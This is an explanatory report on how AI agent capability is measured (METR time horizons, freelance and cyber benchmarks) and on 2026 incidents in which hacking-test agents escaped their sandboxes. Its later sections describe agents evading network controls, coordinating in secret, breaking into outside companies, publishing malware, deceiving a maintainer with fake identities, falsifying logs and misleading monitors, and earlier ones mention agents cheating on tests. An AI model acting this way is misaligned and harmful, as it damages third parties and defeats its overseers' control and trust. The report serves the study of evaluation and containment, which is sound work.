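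The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity, partly because people don't use Claude Code for everything. If a researcher works four times as fast for half of an eight-hour day and spends the other half in meetings, the overall gain is only 2.5 times. People also use agents for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. In one sample of eight pieces of work by a single staff member, this extra work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

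The estimates are rough. METR checked the model's estimates against only 34 human ones, and the two typically differed by a factor of two or three. Most of the model's estimates were too long, which inflates the time savings. Counting only periods with typing may inflate them further, since twenty minutes spent silently reading an agent's work could be counted as no time at all.

The person with the highest factor usually had more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged about 1.05 to 1.5. Running several agents may save time, or people who run several may give them less important jobs, and the records don't show which. Still, the records suggest that METR's trials may have missed part of the benefit, because developers in those trials worked on one task at a time.

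Anthropic has far more records of this kind. Its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December. Over the same period, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The model may have improved, or the staff may have learned to give clearer instructions or choose more suitable jobs. We can't tell from these two figures alone how much each contributed.

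A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it next stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. Anthropic contrasts this with METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

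This may be true, but the gap between 42 minutes and five hours is poor evidence for it, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. The five hours are how long a person would need for the work, not how long the agent takes, and METR's tasks have no user to interrupt and no real consequences. A user who stops an agent after ten minutes may be underusing it, or may have noticed that it was about to make a mistake, such as emailing the wrong customers.

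Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. The two groups may have differed from the start, because people who had a bad first week were presumably less likely to become experienced users. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that the agent earned users' trust.

A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A sample this large makes chance errors very small, but it doesn't remove selection bias. The records leave out jobs that users didn't delegate because they expected the agent to fail or considered the work too sensitive. A high success rate therefore partly reflects how well people choose what to delegate.

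Records of finished code have the same limitation, and code is also hard to translate into value. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents had therefore probably more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the argument. Epoch AI treats the time savings implied by records from OpenAI's Codex project as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The hypothetical year of labour for Bun is an upper bound for the same reason.

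### What evaluators do with all this

Despite these problems, METR's transcript analysis argues that impressive one-off demonstrations are real evidence of capability, and that transcripts can reveal kinds of failure that a tidy benchmark would miss. Evaluators can use both to decide what to test. For example, Nikola Jurkovic had Opus 4.6 rebuild two commercial card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, for a text-only screen, and described both runs in a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates. Two runs are too few to establish a success rate, but they can show whether a kind of task is worth turning into a proper test.

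The Bun rewrite suggests a promising kind of task, since the old program's tests can be used to grade the new one. Measuring a success rate would require repeating the job with the human's help fixed in advance. At Sumner's prices, twenty attempts would cost about $3.3 million, so evaluators are likely to choose a smaller task. They would also need to check more than test results, because METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that had passed one popular benchmark's tests.

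A user report can also give an evaluator reason to doubt a low score. If an agent does badly at translating code in a test while users are publishing working translations, the scaffold may lack a tool or the token limit may be too tight. The evaluator should first check how much of the difference is due to the users' help. Evaluators shouldn't plot Bun as a three-engineer-year task on a time-horizon chart, because Sumner kept redirecting the agents and one project can't supply a success rate. Users' impressions may also not hold in a test without a user, as with the popular belief in the advantages of Claude Code and Codex.

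Third, user reports can help check a formal result. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 75 to 350 minutes). It compared this estimate with its staff's impressions of the model, other benchmark scores and two longer projects that people graded by hand. The projects were a program that tells users when and where to stargaze and a text-based adventure game. METR estimated that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at both, as GPT-5 had, though one attempt at the stargazing program got noticeably further. Like the time horizon, the other evidence pointed to a mild improvement over GPT-5.

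If the staff had found that the model easily finished such projects, the estimate would have looked too low. METR read failed runs to look for faults anyway, and found seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, still well inside the original interval.

The agreement is reassuring, but the pieces of evidence weren't fully independent of each other. OpenAI supplied some of the benchmark scores, and knowing a model's score may bias people's impressions towards it. The hand-marked projects are the strongest of these checks, because a stargazing program either meets its specification or doesn't.

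METR also used experience from outside the test suite to interpret the score. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming tasks but still made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party, so METR treated benchmark results as a rough upper limit on what agents could do in the real world. That was reasonable for the agents of 2025. About six months later, Sumner's agents translated Bun. An engineer watched them for most of 11 days, but the report is still a good reason to recheck the assumption with newer models.

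## What do controlled tests of autonomous work measure?

A controlled test can measure an agent's success rate, which a single project like Bun can't. The evaluator chooses the tasks before the agent starts, gives every agent the same instructions, and records how much time and computing each run uses. The evaluator also counts every failed run, and neither the agent nor its user decides whether the work is good enough.

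These rules remove much of what makes user reports hard to interpret. Nobody can leave out tasks they expect the agent to fail, and failures count as much as successes, even when they are uninteresting. Readers can also see how much each success cost.

Controlled tests take a lot of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff tune the scaffold, then run the agent six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should in theory take a day, but a measurement takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to read suspicious runs.

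Careful controlled testing establishes how often an agent succeeds on the chosen tasks, but those tasks may still differ from the work a reader cares about.

### From task length to a chance of success

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because scores on most benchmarks have no obvious meaning outside the benchmark. To calculate a horizon, METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR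 uses experts' estimates.

For each agent, METR then fits a curve that relates human time to the chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the 50% horizon. The slope b sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and the formula gives one half. Otherwise the result depends on how many times t must double, or halve, to reach h.

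Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2, or −1.2. Since exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, the chance of success is 1/1.30, or 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 3.32), or 23%.

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
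|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so 0.6 times the number of doublings must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. That makes 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is four hours halved 2.31 times, or about 48 minutes. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is about 71 seconds. The four-hour figure is therefore of little use to a business that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

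All these figures measure how many hours the work takes people, not how long an agent runs unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand workers could each do one, so solving them all doesn't demonstrate a longer horizon.

The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer or someone in their first week. An employee who already knows the code could often do the same task much faster, so METR thinks its human times probably overstate how long expert work takes.

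A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with some failures but waste money on others.

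### How long is the horizon now?

In METR's 2025 paper, o3, then one of the leading models, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March already considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

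The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of about 3.6 doublings. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at about 196 days when it enlarged its task set in January, so the interval for this model covers roughly two years of progress. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR, who called the measurement "extremely noisy" and stressed that METR meant the warning seriously.

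METR had run short of long tasks. To estimate an agent's horizon, it needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it can't. According to METR's February 2026 progress report, the tasks that most influenced the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and even the enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. When agents pass nearly every task, one with a 15-hour horizon scores almost the same as one with a 60-hour horizon. Cotra, who now works at METR, adds that human completion times are more often guesses for the longest tasks than for shorter ones.

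In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Those tasks could show that later models had long time horizons, but could not measure them precisely beyond 16 hours.

To address this problem, METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer and some more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse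 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR also uses evidence other than the horizon for its newest assessments. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a strong result in one exercise, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, whose aim is to train a small language model quickly. That may be the best evidence available for such a strong model, but it can't be converted into a horizon in hours.

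The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed older ones less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for error in the times people took to complete the tasks. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a four-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 9.2 hours.

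ErnestScribbler also included people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out. This raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Leaving out failures makes tasks look easier than they are. For example, a task that one expert finishes in three hours and two others give up on would be recorded as a three-hour task.

The estimated rate of progress changed much less, with the doubling time shifting by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every horizon 40% too short doesn't affect how fast horizons grow, but an error that gets worse as tasks get longer does. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would appear shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data.

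Another problem is that the formula assumes every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed this assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, while outside that range the assumption held fairly well. So it was much easier for AI to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases.

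### Freelance projects, judged by people

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The score is the share of projects that pass, rather than a measure of work in hours.

The best agent scored 2.5%, or one project in 40, when the index appeared. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2, the latest model, accounts for about half of the increase.

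A score of 41.3% means that the agent completed 41.3% of the projects acceptably, not that it did 41.3% of each one. A client who handed over ten such projects could expect about four acceptable results, but would have to inspect all ten to find them. The score doesn't include the work of inspecting them. A result that needs five more minutes of work also counts as a failure, the same as one the client would have to throw away.

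The index is still closer to paid work than METR's automatically scored tasks, because a person evaluates the finished product. But freelance work suits an agent better than many other jobs do, since a client generally has to explain the project to a stranger and can judge the result on delivery. An employee's work often depends on unwritten information.

### A hardened network with nobody defending it

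On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built to be harder than its earlier cyber ranges. It has stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier ranges, no weak route deliberately left for a model to find. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

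| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra has only 11 completed runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The agents had no human help, and the times here, unlike time horizons, are how long they actually ran.

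Sol's failures show that the network wasn't simply easy. AISI also saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, behaviour it had never observed on its ranges before. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models reach the Critical level for cyber capability.

Several conditions made the task easier than breaking into a real company:

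- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't describe the public product.
- No security team was watching the network. In most runs an agent had many hours to work, during which a real team might have noticed it and cut off its access.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reasonably concludes that the test shows a big jump in ability, but not that a member of the public could point the model at a real company and break in. The set-up mistake is the hardest of these conditions to defend, because it gave the model extra access by accident. AISI can justify leaving out a security team as a way to isolate one skill, but without new runs nobody can be sure how much the extra access helped.

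An agent with a true success rate of 78% would still get a perfect score over 12 runs about one time in twenty. More importantly, AISI ran one network 12 times, not 12 networks once each, so the perfect scores are much stronger evidence of the agent's reliability on Zero Energy than of its chances elsewhere. Zero Energy no longer separates the two Astra models by success rate, only by time and cost. AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

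### How a good score can mislead

An automatic scorer checks only what its designers thought to check. In the library program, an agent could pass all forty tests with code that gets untested dates wrong or that no one else can read. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic scores.

Counting only the work that people would accept can drastically shorten an agent's horizon. If people rejected half of the passing results from the agent with the four-hour horizon, much as software maintainers did in METR's comparison, its usable success rate would be 25% on four-hour tasks and about 38% on one-hour tasks. If they rejected half at every task length, the agent would have no 50% horizon, because even a perfect automatic score would leave only half the work usable. In practice, they would probably reject a smaller share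 of results on very short tasks, which leave less room for hidden faults.

An agent can also cheat, getting a passing score without doing the task, for instance by changing the failing test. METR searches its runs for cheating with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. Suppose one in five of the example agent's passes on four-hour tasks were cheats. Its honest success rate on those tasks would fall from 50% to 40%, and with the same slope its horizon would shrink from 4 hours to about 2.5. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the agent couldn't have done the task honestly, but it may have cheated only because that was quicker.

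METR's tasks are also less messy than most work. They are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and don't involve negotiating with colleagues or learning of new requirements partway through. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent with a horizon of many hours in programming could therefore have a horizon of minutes in another job.

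A model may also have seen the answers during training. OpenAI suspected this after GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Memorised answers may explain much of the 61-point difference, but the newer flaws may also have been harder, and the two scores alone can't separate these explanations. New or private tasks reduce the risk. METR keeps its tasks private, and Zero Energy was new when the Astra models attempted it, so their success is unlikely to have come from memorised answers.

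### When tests and users disagree

High test scores and disappointing results at work can both be accurate. The best recent evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), on agents' performance in the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of the figures. For assignments estimated to take a person two to four hours, the share that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For assignments of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work mattered at least as much as the length. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs and 25% when writing the code that serves models to users.

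In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that figures like these, from OpenAI and Google, contradict extrapolations of METR's chart. One extrapolation gives the best model on 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure at an 80% success rate, which puts the internal figure at about 12 minutes.

The ratio overstates the conflict between measurements. METR never measured the 26.7 hours, which comes from converting scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks into METR's units. When Naam compares the same models, the ratio falls from 133 to 33. The choice of 80% matters too, as METR's formula shows when applied to OpenAI's figures. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands, these are the results:

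| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

This is a crude calculation from two points per month, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. It gives a 50% horizon that doubled about every five months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend, and an 80% horizon that hardly grew. This suggests how people looking at the same agents could disagree about progress, since those who use them for first drafts may have noticed far more improvement since March than those who need jobs done without checking.

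Naam's main point holds despite the objection to the ratio. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 early in the year, while OpenAI's agents reached about two hours on the company's real assignments in October. The figures are for different models and are based on different definitions of success. For example, a researcher might step in because a project changed, and some assignments may have been impossible for anyone. But much of the difference is probably due to METR's use of clean tasks, and a manager who expected a 12-hour horizon on ordinary assignments would have been badly wrong.

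How much weight evidence deserves depends on the claim. One verified success shows that an agent can do a job, however many tests it has failed, but barely changes the estimate of how often it will succeed. A few stories about failures are a poor reason to reject a high benchmark score, since even a good agent fails sometimes. A full count of failures on a company's own assignments is much stronger evidence, and should outweigh a benchmark when the company decides what to delegate. Impressions of how much time an agent saves deserve the least weight, given how badly the developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed.

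Some organisations test models on their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index. The result covers one small organisation, so it is narrow evidence about the models in general, but it is better evidence than the index for Epoch staff deciding which tasks to give the models.

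## What happened when tests with safeguards removed reached real systems?

Evaluators who switch off an agent's safeguards rely on the test environment to contain its mistakes. In 2026, containment failed in tests of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models, including tests that AISI ran. Agents working on hacking exercises acted against companies and people outside the exercises. The organisations disclosed the first of these cases between 21 July and 5 August.

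The three best-documented sets of tests differed in whether the agents were supposed to have internet access and in what information they had about the limits of the task.

| Who ran the test | Safeguards | Internet access | Stated scope | Who noticed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classifiers off, other safeguards reduced | Blocked, but agents got out | Each task specified the flaw to use | Hugging Face saw the break-in; OpenAI later traced it to its own models | Control of parts of Hugging Face's systems; theft of private code and data |
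| Anthropic | Classifiers and misuse monitoring off | Open by mistake, though the prompt denied it | None | Anthropic, in later reviews | Break-ins at four organisations; theft of user data and deletion of records |
| AISI | Cyber classifiers off | Open on purpose | No explicit ban on acting online or deceiving people | AISI's security monitoring | No lasting harm found; a few limited effects |

### OpenAI: two months of warnings

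In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an agent must turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. In July, OpenAI ran the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model it had trained to be highly persistent. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access and could get software only from an internal store.

OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to May. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to get past the network controls while working on a task that depended on files it couldn't reach. Within a week, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were leaving one another messages. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

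On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the software store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity continued until 4 July, when it overloaded the store and made it unavailable. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, shut down the affected store and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

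Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for its users, gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, 23 days after the June alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own models might be responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

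Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the July attack, which came from later runs and used a different way out. But if the leaders in charge of incident response had understood that the agents were communicating, they would have had a good reason not to resume testing on 7 July. Acting on the May warnings might have helped even more, because OpenAI trained the research model while agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The model could have learned both behaviors before the evaluation began.

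OpenAI also let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research investigate at the company for six days. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and about 700 joined the attack. These agents were well organised. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came from it.

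The two reports disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), within four hours the agents had a cheat that would work on any ExploitGym task. They didn't rely on it because they thought the scorer would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI had apparently never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

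METR's account is based on a closer reading of the agents' messages, but it also has limits. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors use.

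### Anthropic: a review that missed a case

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own past tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. All six took place in an environment built by Irregular, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

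In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It took user data and login details, and in one run it deleted a user's account. It also found accounts that earlier intruders seemed to have left behind. The account names suggested that those intruders had also been doing a capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic suspects they were other AI agents.

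Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into the company's live database.

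The remaining incident involved an unreleased research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. It broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

The review relied on an AI agent to search the records and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outside machine and read one person's private information.

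A letter from the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, had asked Anthropic what the 141,006 runs covered and whether the three incidents were the only ones. To answer the second question, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

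That is reassuring, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. A model that reads transcripts can also be misled by them. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, run on the Mythos 5 incident, flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed.

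Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the chance that Claude will attack outsiders when it is able to. The total includes every run in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, and in most of them Claude presumably had a working target and little reason to look elsewhere. The rate could be far higher with a very hard task and an open connection, as AISI found in the same month.

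### AISI: nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines, and AISI stopped the evaluation within an hour. The agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The Record notes that this deception of real people sets the case apart from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It also reports that a smaller model that summarised Mythos 5's reasoning seemed at one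 point to refuse to continue because the plans involved deceiving people.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

Chance would rarely produce a gap this large between Mythos 5 and Sol if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one long effort by a single agent. The figures are good evidence that Mythos 5 could behave this way repeatedly, but 21% is a poor estimate of how often it would do so in another test.

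AISI found no resulting harm, though it says a few actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. It doesn't credit its own precautions for the lack of harm. In several cases, an attempt failed only because an alert person stopped it.

### Meta: another misconfigured test

Meta's case became public the day after AISI's. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company's systems and changed some of them. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, and Irregular had failed to block internet access. CyberInsider reported that Irregular said this was the same problem it had already disclosed alongside Anthropic, and that the model hadn't escaped from a sandbox.

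One supplier's mistake could account for the open connection in all five Anthropic and Meta incidents, so they are not independent evidence that tests were going wrong across the industry. The mistake doesn't explain what the models did with the connection, and it is unrelated to the OpenAI and AISI cases. Another evaluator, METR (2026), said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

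### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models' prompt stated that they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning they mostly described the outside world as a simulation, so they seemed to have made an understandable mistake. The company was also reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

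By September, Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. The open connection was still the immediate cause, but Anthropic now also found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote to judge what Claude believed. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, but the September findings are Anthropic's own.

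To test for biased reasoning, Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had seen during the incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems, while the model had clearly described only about 1% that way during the incident.

The fresh copies hadn't read the false statement about the internet, which makes this comparison weaker evidence against the agent than it seems. An agent that trusts its instructions should begin by doubting that anything it reaches is real. If it initially puts the chance that it is on the real internet at 1%, and then sees something ten times as likely there as in a simulation, its estimate should rise to about 9%. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise it to about 50%, and a third to about 91%. The false statement can therefore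 excuse the first few errors, but not nearly 1,900 actions in which most of the outputs looked real.

The evidence of recklessness is stronger. The researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then mentioned in its reasoning that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time, with or without the added signs. It abandoned its original route only when the researchers stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated alternative.

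The replays also made the July case less reassuring. When the researchers restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but its original decision to back off looks partly like luck.

Anthropic also used tools that turn a model's internal activity into words. The results suggested that Mythos 5 sometimes internally represented the environment as real while writing that it was fake. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions.

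### Impossible tasks, false statements and missing scope

According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, though a better agent may be able to solve them. These tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Working time may explain some of this difference, since agents stuck on hard tasks may keep working for longer, and agents were more likely to join in the longer OpenAI let them work. Still, a factor of 47 is hard to explain unless being stuck played a large part.

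The research model in Anthropic's tests was stuck too, because its target had shut down. When the researchers replayed the test from that point and gave the model a way to end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task within four turns in every replay. The early Opus 4.6 had repeatedly tried to leave and couldn't. For these two models, the lack of an exit probably explains much of what followed.

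Faulty prompts only partly explain the behaviour at AISI. They led some agents to conclude that no legitimate solution existed, but AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed.

The false statement that there was no internet can't be the whole explanation either, because Mythos 5 also acted against outsiders when AISI deliberately gave it internet access. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, so the agent may have made a similar mistake without anyone misleading it.

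For Opus 4.7, what mattered was permission. It knew that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to be part of the exercise. In replays of that run, Anthropic's researchers changed what the model saw:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
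| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

With the notice in place, nearly all the remaining actions only read information. A clear statement of scope at the start might therefore have prevented this incident, which in July Anthropic considered the most damaging.

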